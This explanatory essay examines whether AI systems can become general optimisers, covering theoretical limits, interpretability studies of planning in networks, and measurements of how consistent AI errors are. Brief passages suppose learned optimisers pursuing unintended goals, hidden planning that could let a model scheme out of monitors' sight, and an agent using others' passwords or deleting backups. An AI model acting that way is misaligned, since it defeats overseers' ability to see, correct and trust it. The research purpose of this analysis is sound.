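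Anyone who argues that an AI can't plan well because planning takes exponential time needs more than P ≠ NP to support the claim. P ≠ NP would rule out a polynomial-time method for solving every case of 3-SAT, but not a method that takes about 2^√n steps for n variables. With 10,000 variables, that would be about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for trying every assignment.

Some hardness results don't rely on such assumptions. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports an AI-written proof that calculating a quantity called the permanent of a table of numbers takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. The result applies to one kind of calculation and leaves P versus NP open.

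Lance Fortnow, who co-writes Computational Complexity, doubts that hardness is much of a barrier in practice. In *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), he says people now rarely meet a problem they can't solve unless they go looking for one. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he asks what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do.

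### No free lunch

A different objection to general optimisers is that no search method can be better than blind guessing in general. It rests on the "no free lunch" theorems for optimisation, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that all search methods that never check the same candidate twice perform equally well on average over all possible objectives.

Suppose there are four boxes, each either empty or containing a coin, and a searcher opens two. Averaged over all 16 possible arrangements, every strategy finds one coin, because whatever the first box opened contains, the second one opened is equally likely to be full or empty.

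Now suppose the first two boxes always match, and so do the last two, which leaves only four arrangements. A searcher who opens the first box, then its neighbour if there was gold or a box from the other pair if there wasn't, finds 1.25 coins on average. One who does the opposite finds 0.75.

The theorems apply to the first situation, where the boxes already opened provide no information about the rest. The real world is more like the second, because objects stay where people leave them and methods that worked yesterday usually work today. Legg and Hutter's measure also avoids the theorems, because it gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones. The theorems rule out an optimiser that beats its rivals on every conceivable objective, but most conceivable objectives are patternless lists of scores that nobody would want to pursue.

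### The energy cost of erasing information

Physics also limits computation. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit rules out some brute-force searches. Suppose a program tests every possible plan of yes-or-no decisions and erases one bit per plan. With 100 decisions, the minimum energy is 3.6 billion joules, or about 1,000 kilowatt-hours, which a household might use in a few months. With 200 decisions, it is as much as the Sun gives off in 380,000 years.

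A program that discards bad plans early can avoid using most of this energy. A machine that could run its steps backwards would also use less in principle, because Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information. The bound rules out unlimited searching on a finite supply of energy, but it doesn't limit how good a plan an efficient search could find.

### What observation adds to control

An agent can't correct a problem it doesn't know about. The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd made this precise in 2000, using entropy, which here means uncertainty in bits about a system's state. Their theorem is:

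greatest reduction with observation ≤ greatest reduction without it + information gained

The middle term is the largest reduction in entropy that any action taken without observing the system could achieve from any starting point. The last term is the number of bits of information about the system that the controller gains by observing it.

Suppose a coin lies under a cup, equally likely to be heads or tails, and a robot can either turn it over or leave it. Without looking, the robot can't reduce the uncertainty. If it looks first, it can make sure the coin shows heads, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty. If its camera is right only 90 per cent of the time, it gains 0.531 bits. The coin then ends up heads 90 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so the reduction again equals the information gained. But if the robot could also pick the coin up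 and place it heads up by touch, it could make sure the coin shows heads without looking.

An agent can achieve more bits of optimisation than it observes, if we measure optimisation by how improbable the result was. Suppose a vault has two 100-bit codes, and a switch determines which one works. An agent knows both codes. Someone typing at random would open the vault with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so opening it scores 100 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. If the agent can't see the switch, it guesses correctly half the time and averages 50 bits. If it can, it always scores 100, so observing one bit adds an average of 50 bits of optimisation.

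This is consistent with the theorem, because uncertainty about whether the vault will open falls only from one bit to zero. But seeing the answer to a yes-or-no question can at most double an agent's chance of success and its average score, because an agent that can't see the answer can guess at random and be right half the time, whatever the answer is. Ten such observations can multiply both by at most 1,024.

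Most of the agent's power over the vault came from already knowing the codes. An AI that has learned a great deal in training might likewise need very little new information to do something improbable, so restricting what it can observe may not greatly limit what it can do.

### An agent inside its own world

AIXI exchanges signals with its environment, but no part of the environment computes its choices. Real agents are made of the same material as the world they act on. Demski and Garrabrant call this embedded agency, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several problems it causes.

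The first limit is size. Suppose a computer with a terabyte of memory had to store an exact model of the room it is in. The model would have to include the contents of that memory, which would leave no space for the rest of the room. A program can contain a copy of its own code, since code is often compact, but it can't simulate everything around it, including itself running the simulation, in full detail and in time to act on the result.

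The second problem is that the true world may not be among the possibilities the agent considers. AIXI's guarantees depend on the environments it considers including the one it is in. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that this condition fails when the environment contains another AIXI, because AIXI considers only environments that a program can at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself can't be approximated this way.

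The third is self-reference. Suppose someone offers an agent a prize for being unpredictable, so the agent predicts what it will do and then does the opposite. Its prediction must be wrong, however clever it is. An agent inside the world also can't think through every consequence of its beliefs before it has to act, so it will be uncertain even about questions that logic alone could settle.

One possible remedy is for AIXI to predict its own actions and its observations as parts of a single history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied such a variant in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* and set out to prove that it still fails in ways people had long suspected.

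These problems rule out an agent that models the whole world exactly and is guaranteed to act optimally, but not one that uses a rough model containing a rough sketch of itself, as people do. A driver can plan a journey without simulating her own brain and still allow for getting tired after four hours.

### Are optimisers vanishingly rare?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue that even if optimisers are possible, we shouldn't expect AI to become one easily. A language model is a dynamical system, which means that its state changes step by step according to a rule. Systems that optimise a fixed loss (a score to make as low as possible) are "measure zero in the space of all dynamical systems". If you pick a number between 0 and 1 at random, the probability of getting exactly 0.5 is zero, although 0.5 is one of the possibilities. Hägele and colleagues think that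 choosing a dynamical system at random would be just as unlikely to produce an optimiser, and that the difficulty grows as models become able to do more things. (They also measured how consistent the errors of AI models are.)

Much depends on what we count as optimising. For example, suppose a system has 10 possible states and a rule that specifies which state follows each one. There are 10¹⁰ such rules.

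| What the rule must do | Share of rules with 10 states | With 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Improve at every step on a ranking fixed in advance, then stay at the best state | 1 in 27,557 | About 1 in 10⁴⁴ |
| Always end up at a best state fixed in advance | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Always end up at the same state, whichever it is | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

Systems that constantly improve on one particular ranking are extremely rare, but systems that eventually reach a particular state are much less rare. The risk argument doesn't require constant improvement, since a driver who starts by heading away from the airport can still get there.

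The "measure zero" claim also depends on requiring the system to optimise one loss *exactly*. If you slightly reshape a valley, a ball will still roll to the bottom, though the bottom may have moved. Systems that optimise approximately can therefore keep doing so after small changes, and approximate optimisers are the ones that matter for risk.

A more basic reply is that nobody chooses AI systems at random. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* quotes Claude Opus 4.5's response that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero. By the same reasoning, language models should produce gibberish, but they don't because training pushes them towards useful behaviour. The critique adds that the leading AI companies are making the "considerable effort" that Hägele and colleagues say an optimiser would require.

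Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of Hägele's co-authors, accepted Claude's answer and said it was the point, because almost every interesting property of a dynamical system has measure zero and developers usually have to work hard to get each one. He agreed that smarter models will act more like optimisers of the outcomes they were trained to achieve, but his question was about the failures that remain. A perfectly trained model would be both a perfect optimiser and perfectly faithful to its training objective, so he thought the important question was which of the two an imperfect model falls short of. He said companies work to reduce the total number of errors but put little effort into changing which kinds of errors models make.

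On this reading, the measure-zero argument supports only the claim that systems don't have the ability to optimise by default, and that we shouldn't assume this ability is easier to train than the right goal. It doesn't show that general optimisers are impossible or even unlikely. The ability might be easier to train, because noticing an obstacle and trying another way helps with almost every task, so almost every task can reinforce it. The difference between "finish the job" and "finish the job without using other people's passwords" only affects training when a password is within reach and someone checks whether it was used. Counting dynamical systems can't settle which is easier, because that depends on how training works.

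### Chess engines and natural selection

Chess is an example of how little a worst-case result may matter. With unlimited computing power, a program could play perfectly by checking every possible continuation. Computer scientists have proved, without relying on any unproved hypothesis, that perfect play takes exponential time as the board grows. Even the ordinary board has around 10⁴⁴ legal positions. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, and that was enough to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Today's engines are much stronger but still don't play perfectly.

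So a machine can be far better than any human at choosing actions in a problem that nobody can solve exactly. But a chess engine has an exact model of its world, which has no hidden information and doesn't contain the engine, and the rules define its objective. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, was somewhat more general. It used one learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, though it trained a separate network for each.

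Natural selection works under the conditions that chess leaves out. It operates inside the physical world, has no model of it and uses only the energy available, yet it produced eyes and wings. It does badly where planning is needed, because each intermediate form has to be good enough to survive. In a giraffe, the nerve that controls the voice box runs from the brain down the neck, loops round an artery near the heart and goes back up. A designer would have taken the nerve straight to the voice box, but selection could only lengthen the arrangement that the giraffe's ancestors already had.

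Natural selection also took about four billion years, so it doesn't show that anyone can build a general optimiser quickly. Its most relevant product is people, who can pursue objectives in chess, farming, politics and spaceflight using a brain that runs on about 20 watts. The theorems therefore don't rule out a physical system with that range of abilities.

Human ability doesn't show how far machines could exceed it, but none of these limits restricts machines to the human level. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million human brains, and childbirth doesn't limit its size as it does the brain's. Humans are weaker evidence for the other part of the risk argument, that a system would single-mindedly pursue one objective, because most people have many aims.

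## Do trained neural networks search for ways to reach a goal?

A network that gets through a maze may have stored the right turn for every junction, or it may work out a route from the layout. Either way, it would behave the same in that one maze. Hubinger and colleagues would call it a learned optimiser only if it works out the route by searching for routes that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it.

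A learned optimiser's objective may differ from the one used in training. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, an agent gets a reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, an agent that searches for routes to red things will skilfully navigate to those objects instead of the doors. An agent that had only memorised which turns to take in training would probably get lost.

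### Why training might produce search

One reason to expect learned optimisers is that search helps a network with new tasks. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which training can apply only a fixed amount of selection, measured in bits. Training can use those bits to form habits, in which case it has to divide them among all the tasks, or to build a search procedure that helps with every task.

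Suppose training has 10,000 bits to use, and building a procedure that contributes x bits to each task takes x² of them. (The original model doesn't specify how many bits building the procedure takes.) If the remaining bits are divided equally among N tasks, each task gets a total of (10,000 − x²)/N + x bits.

| Number of different tasks | Bits per task from habits alone | Best total per task | Part of the total that comes from search |
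|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,002.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 125 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Search makes almost no difference with ten tasks, but with a thousand it is worth abandoning habits altogether. In the model, each task needs completely different behaviour. In practice, though, a habit such as reading the error message helps with many programming tasks, so habits are more useful than the table suggests.

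A second reason training might produce search is that search can store complicated behaviour compactly. Listing every turn in a long maze takes a lot of space, but a short program can find a path through any maze. Training that favours simple solutions might therefore produce a general maze solver even if it used only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a network that predicts people, who often pursue goals, may reuse its machinery for predicting them to pursue goals itself.

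There are also reasons to expect that trained networks don't search. Search takes computation each time the network runs, so any pressure for speed favours habits over search. Training also improves a network in small steps, so it might never produce a complete search procedure if a partial one is no better than none.

### Telling a plan from a habit

When a network processes an input, each layer computes numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small program, known as a probe, to predict from these numbers what the network will do several steps later. A correct prediction doesn't prove that the network is planning. If a line of verse ends in "grab it", a probe might predict that the next line will end in "rabbit" just because the activations record the sound of "grab it".

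*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets two conditions for planning. The network must represent a later word in advance, and that representation must affect the words that come before it. For example, if a network is planning to end a line with "rabbit" and someone replaces that representation with one for "green", the middle of the line should change so that it leads to "green".

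A plan is different from an objective. Changing one planned journey changes only that journey, but changing the destination a planner works from should produce a suitable new route from every starting point. That result would show Flint's retargetability inside a network, and it would be much better evidence of a learned optimiser than an altered plan.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a hand-written search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network processes each position once and suggests a move, yet it has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

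The researchers picked about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't, because these were likely to require looking ahead. In one, White gives up a knight to a black pawn and then delivers checkmate with a rook. The knight move is good only because of the rook move that follows.

The network has separate activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. Replacing them for the square where the third move would land (the rook's move, in the example) made the correct first move much less likely, with an average effect equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The most important of the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the square changed in the altered position, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per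 cent.

They also found a connection that carries information back from the third move's square to the first move's. It is one of about 1.5 million numbers of its type, but in more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. A probe identified the third move 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the destination square alone in an untrained copy of the network.

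Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers alternative lines. In some positions it processes information up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves.

But look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the right move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead was working normally, but the later layers favoured safe play, and 87 per cent of these puzzles required a sacrifice. When the team reduced the weight the network gave to avoiding the opponent's threats, it solved 72 per cent of them.

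Leela's network also estimates the chance of winning from any position. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, it rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move it had chosen. So the network had look-ahead and a way to score results, but its tendency to choose cautious moves overrode both. With enough time, the full engine finds the right moves, because its hand-written search uses the network's estimates. The full engine is clearly an optimiser by Hubinger's definition, but the network alone combines look-ahead with tendencies like this one.

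### How a network plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes on to targets in a small warehouse. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out in unusual detail how a neural network plays the game. The network learned by trial and error from rewards, without a built-in planning procedure.

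It has 96 channels, each of which is a grid of numbers laid over the board. The team classified 59 of them as path channels, which hold the plan. The network builds and revises the plan like this:

1. It represents a route as a trail of high numbers. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Some channels hold pushes for the next ten or so moves and others hold later ones, so two boxes can cross the same square in different directions at different times.
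2. It starts trails next to the boxes and the targets.
3. It extends each trail one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two meet. The weights that continue a trail in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it, so a trail turns mainly when it can't go straight on.
4. It drops dead ends. A wall puts a negative number at the end of a trail, and the weights that extend trails also spread this number back along it. The failed part fades, and a different turning can take over.
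5. It chooses between rival routes. If two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. When they erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels it solved fell by 58 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 11 per cent. Because there are more path channels, the team also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, and the share fell by 41 per cent. They could make the network take a different move 88 per cent of the time by editing the channels for box and player movements.

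The test of how the network drops dead ends is especially convincing. In one level, the team turned the negative numbers at a wall into positive ones, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. We wouldn't expect that mistake from a general habit of avoiding walls. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped a trail from fading in 85 per cent of cases in the long-term channels, but only 49 per cent in the short-term channels, where negative numbers also have other uses.

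The account also helped the team improve the network. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger ones its trails faded before they met. It failed every zig-zag level larger than 15 by 15. After the team multiplied the weights that maintain the trails by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. The team also trained four other networks separately, and these developed the same main mechanisms.

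### Does the Sokoban network have its own objective?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a learned optimiser that acts as an agent. They argue that the numbers in the path channels serve as scores as well as plans, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network selects the highest one.

These scores differ from the reward used in training. The network lost 0.1 points for every step, so shorter routes earned more reward, but the path channels don't record how long a route is. The network usually chooses short routes only because their trails meet sooner. To check this, the team gave it two unfinished routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. It chose the longer route, but switched to the shorter one when the team left three squares missing from the longer route instead of two.

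This is a harmless example of what Hubinger and colleagues worried about, a network that plans competently by a standard slightly different from the one it was trained on. The evidence that the network contains an explicit objective is weaker. The same numbers encode both the plan and its score, so the objective isn't a separate part that someone could replace without changing the planner. The preference for whichever route connects first may be just a side effect of how trails grow.

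A stronger test would leave the picture of the board unchanged and edit only the channels that mark targets, so that they show a target in an empty corner. If the network then pushed boxes into that corner on many boards, we could say that an internal representation of the goal was directing its plans. Even then, the goal would concern only boxes and squares, and the network has no way to represent a person about to switch it off.

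Some of its behaviour is still unexplained. It sometimes switches between boxes to save walking, and moving an obstacle that seems irrelevant can change its route.

### Planning a rhyme

Some language models prepare for words they haven't written yet. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found representations of "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun, so the model had candidate rhymes in advance rather than improvising most of the line and looking for a rhyme at the end.

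When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" while the model was writing 25 other poems, and 70 per cent of the lines ended with the inserted word. One line about moonlight, which originally ended in "night", became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the original couplet, changing the planned word affected the line only if they changed it at the line break.

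This meets both conditions for planning, since the model represents the last word early and writes towards it. But the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some plans. It also isn't clear that the model scores "rabbit" and "habit" against an objective, because learned associations with the rhyme and the subject could activate both words, one more strongly than the other.

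Other language models can rhyme without planning in this way. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for rhyme plans in several models whose weights are public. Google's Gemma-3-27B was the only one in which information at the line break affected the rhyme.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly, a model has to write "an" before "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) succeeded consistently. When writing verse, the models tracked the sound they needed and when the line was about to end, but even the large ones didn't work backwards from a chosen word. We therefore can't tell from a good rhyme whether a model planned it.

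### Optimising a prediction

Some networks contain optimisation but don't plan. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict number sequences, each generated by a hidden rule. Once training ends and its weights stop changing, a network has to infer the rule from the part of the sequence it has already received to predict well.

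Suppose a sequence begins 1, 2, 4. A simple way to predict the next number is to multiply the last one by some factor *m*. We can start with *m* = 0 and improve it by gradient descent, the method Flint's square-root program uses. To reduce the squared errors on the two known steps, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4, we repeatedly add 0.1 × (10 − 5*m*) to *m*. The first three updates raise *m* to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so the predictions for the next number are 4, 6 and 7. Further updates bring the prediction closer to 8, which is the right answer if the rule is to double each time.

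von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of a simplified transformer can carry out one of these steps. They then found evidence that trained transformers do something similar across several layers, although nobody had programmed them to. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proved that, under a certain condition on the data, training a one-layer linear transformer leads it to perform one step of gradient descent. A stronger condition is needed for the result to recover the true rule.

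Some designers now build the optimisation into the network. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer that solves for the best factor, 2 in the example, each time a new item arrives, rather than taking one small step towards it. The full version uses tables of numbers instead of a single factor, can give less weight to older items and includes a penalty for large values. Language models with this layer and up to a billion parameters predicted new text better than comparable transformers, but were worse at recalling details from earlier in the text.

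Minimising a prediction error like this differs from pursuing an outcome in the world. Suppose the numbers are temperatures in a greenhouse. The error measures how well *m* fits the readings so far, and the network can reduce it only by changing *m*, because those readings are already in the past. Opening a vent would alter future readings but wouldn't improve the fit to the old ones. A forecast wouldn't score better for making itself come true, either. In Demski's terms, the network selects among predictors but doesn't control the greenhouse.

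An agent could use such a predictor to work out what opening the vent would do. But the goal of keeping the greenhouse at a certain temperature would have to come from somewhere else. So the finding that transformers optimise internally fits the idea of a learned optimiser but gives little support to the claim that they pursue goals.

### How far ahead could a transformer search?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that the distance it can look ahead before each word can grow very quickly as layers are added. They considered a network that receives a map of one-way links between places and has to find a route to a given target. The network uses depth-first search, following links to new places and going back whenever it reaches a dead end.

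A one-layer transformer can do this on densely connected maps only if its size, measured by how much information the layer can carry to one position, grows with the square of the number of places. With two layers, the size needs to grow only slightly faster than the number of places. A network with *k* layers, where *k* is at least 3, can be built to check 1 + 2^(*k*−3) links ahead, which is 2 links with three layers, 5 with five and 129 with ten. The range grows this way because each extra layer can combine what earlier layers found. If every place already has a record of what it can reach within four links, combining those records covers eight.

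Ma and Sojoudi also proved that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from carefully chosen examples and then apply it to new maps. However, the network outputs each place it visits, so most of its search is visible. Because the prompt supplies the target, the proof shows that training can teach a transformer to search for a target it has been given, but not that the transformer will acquire a target of its own.

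Ordinary language models don't necessarily search well without this sort of training. In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had models explore a branching structure while seeing only one part of it at a time, with rough hints about which branches were promising. Qwen3-8B did about as well as picking an available branch at random, and it did worse when it reasoned first. Further training on examples of search improved its results. These were small models, so their scores are weak evidence about the best ones, but they suggest that a model can be good at language without being good at search.

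### Frontier models

No published account of planning in a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is comparable to the account of the Sokoban network. The best evidence of planning in language models concerns the last word of a line or the choice between "a" and "an". Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

Hubinger and colleagues' arguments suggest that frontier models are a likely place for learned optimisers to appear. These models train on a huge variety of tasks and on text by people pursuing goals. They can also write down intermediate results, which makes long searches easier but reduces the need for hidden search, because an agent can search in writing instead. People can follow that search by reading the text, at least if the agent acts on what it writes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that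 unwritten planning is more worrying, since a model could use it to scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor its text.

The lack of evidence for hidden search in frontier models is not strong evidence that it is absent. To find a plan, researchers usually have to guess what form it takes, such as a square on a board or a word at the end of a line. It is much harder to guess how a network would represent a plan to move a company's billing program to a new database. Even if researchers found a planner, they couldn't be sure how the model would behave, because habits could override the planner, as they do in Leela.

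A convincing experiment on the database agent would change its internal representation of the goal but leave its written instructions alone. For example, researchers might alter that representation so that it specified a different database from the one in the instructions. If the agent then revised its list of changes, ran different tests and found ways round obstacles that arose only with the substitute, it would be hard to deny that it was searching for ways to reach a goal. If it only wrote the substitute's name in its next sentence, the researchers would have found a representation of the database's name rather than of the goal.

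## Are the errors of AI models consistent or random?

Suppose a company gives ten copies of its database agent the same job, and all ten fail. If every copy deleted the same backup files, we would suspect that training had given the agent an unwanted habit or aim. If one copy deleted the backups, another edited the wrong table and a third stopped halfway, it would be hard to name an aim that all these failures served.

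A system that competently pursues the wrong objective should fail consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) predicted that highly capable AI would be more likely to fail in scattered, self-defeating ways. Under his hot mess theory, the more intelligent an entity is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a single goal.

### The survey behind the theory

Sohl-Dickstein began with people, who seem to be the most intelligent animals but often change their aims and sabotage their own plans. Language models struck him as similar. When one did something unexpected, it almost never had a clear goal of its own, and its behaviour depended on small details such as the wording of the prompt.

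To test the theory, he recruited 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience or machine learning. Four listed 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. (One person both listed and ranked.) He asked those six to judge how well a single fixed utility function would explain the entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a "hot mess" that undermines itself. This is looser than preference coherence, which is about whether an agent's choices fit one consistent set of preferences.

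The raters who judged coherence tended to rate the smarter living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models as less coherent. But these ratings are opinions, and the raters often disagreed about coherence, though they largely agreed about intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and suggests that a crow might seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because we understand fewer of the crow's actions.

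Commenters on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the LessWrong discussion of his essay, offered other explanations. One thought that the raters were judging how simple an entity is to describe, rather than how coherent it is. A rat in a box with a lever that dispenses water might pull the lever when thirsty, and an oak tree never would, but the oak still seems more coherent because there is less to explain. The same commenter pointed out that the institutions on the list were well known. If an institution can become well known by being either very intelligent or very coherent, well-known institutions will often have one quality without the other, even if the two are unrelated among institutions in general.

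A more serious objection is that an incoherent agent can still do enormous harm to a weaker one. People kill amoebas when they pour bleach down a drain, even though amoebas behave more consistently than people do. Sohl-Dickstein partly anticipates this by suggesting that an entity's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. If total ability rises from 10 to 100 while that fraction falls from 80 to 30 per cent, effective ability still rises from 8 to 30. One commenter added that developers and customers select for effective ability, so AI systems that are capable but too incoherent to use their ability will lose out to their rivals.

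### Splitting errors into bias and variance

In their 2026 study, Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, measured the errors of AI models directly. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = squared bias + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if a model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, and close to 1 if nearly all of its error comes from variation between attempts.

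Suppose two models each get 10 per cent of their answers wrong, and we score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. One model is consistent and always fails the same tenth of the questions, while the other is erratic and has a one-in-ten chance of failing each question every time it is asked.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent model | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
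| Erratic model | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The consistent model always scores 0 on the questions it fails, which is 1 short of perfect. Its squared bias on those questions is therefore 1, which averages to 0.1 over all the questions. It has no variance because it never changes an answer. The erratic model's average score on every question is 0.9, so its squared bias is 0.1², or 0.01. Nine attempts in ten score 0.1 above that average and one scores 0.9 below it, so the variance is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

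For multiple-choice questions, the team looked at the probability the model gave to each option, and the score depends on how one measures error. A model that picks blindly among four options scores 0.5 with squared differences, but about 0.93 with the team's main measure, which uses Kullback–Leibler divergence. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's mistakes are random. The trends looked similar on both measures, so they are more informative than the individual scores.

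### Longer attempts and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They used two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (difficult science questions) and MMLU (exam questions on many subjects). They also used SWE-bench, in which an agent has to fix bugs in real software, and a set of safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

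Their most robust finding is that errors become more incoherent as attempts get longer. This held for every model and type of task they tested, whether they measured length in words of reasoning or in an agent's actions. In one of the most extreme cases, Claude Sonnet 4 was repeatedly asked the same question about being disconnected, and it switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

Longer reasoning goes with higher error-incoherence even among attempts at the same question. So although models reason for longer on harder questions, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this pattern. The team divided the attempts at each question into those longer and shorter than the median for that question. On GPQA, the two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence. SWE-bench showed a similar pattern.

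The comparison still doesn't show that longer reasoning *causes* scattered errors. One critic suggested that a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one can, in which case the scatter would come from the question rather than the model. A model might also reason for longer on attempts where it is already confused. When the researchers raised the limit on reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Long attempts may therefore be a sign of confusion, and making a model reason for longer may slightly reduce the scatter in its errors.

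The effect of a model's size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it tended to rise with size. This was because bias fell with size on all groups of questions, but on the hardest group variance fell more slowly than bias. Error-incoherence can therefore rise even as a model improves. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.2 on hard questions, and a larger one has 0.15 for both, the larger model has lower variance and lower total error (0.3 rather than 0.5), but its error-incoherence is higher (0.5 rather than 0.4).

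*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the rising trends for Qwen3 look like noise. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a rise on the hardest of five groups of MMLU questions, but a fall on the other four. Meta's Llama 3 models didn't show a rise even on the hardest group. These results support the claim that making a model larger doesn't reliably make its remaining errors more consistent, but not the stronger original theory that smarter systems are generally less coherent.

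Averaging several attempts reduces error-incoherence. The team took 320 attempts by o4-mini at each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As the mathematics predicts, variance fell in proportion to the size of the group while bias stayed the same. If we average ten attempts by the erratic model in the table, its variance falls from 0.09 to 0.009 and its error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.47. Averaging would not help the consistent model. It is also of limited use to an agent, because actions such as deleting a customer's files can't be repeated and averaged.

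### Training a network to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model learns the right objective before it learns to pursue that objective reliably. They trained small transformers to imitate a simple optimiser moving downhill on a quadratic function, which is like a smooth bowl with a single lowest point. The function was

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where x is the current position, b is the bottom of the bowl and A is a table of numbers that determines how steep the bowl is in each direction. They used four dimensions, and the bowl curved 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its shallowest.

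The experiment worked like this:

1. A hand-written program started at a random point and repeatedly took a step of length 0.005 in the steepest downhill direction. The team recorded 20,000 of these paths, each 4,096 steps long.
2. They trained transformers with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position, writing out the numbers digit by digit.
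3. They gave each transformer 4,096 starting points and let it take 2,048 steps from each, relying on its own predictions.
4. They compared the places where it finished with the bottom of the bowl.

If a transformer's paths finish close together but in the wrong place, its error is mostly bias. If they finish all around the bottom, its error is mostly variance. (The transformers always chose their most probable output, so the variation here comes from the different starting points, rather than from repeated attempts at the same problem.)

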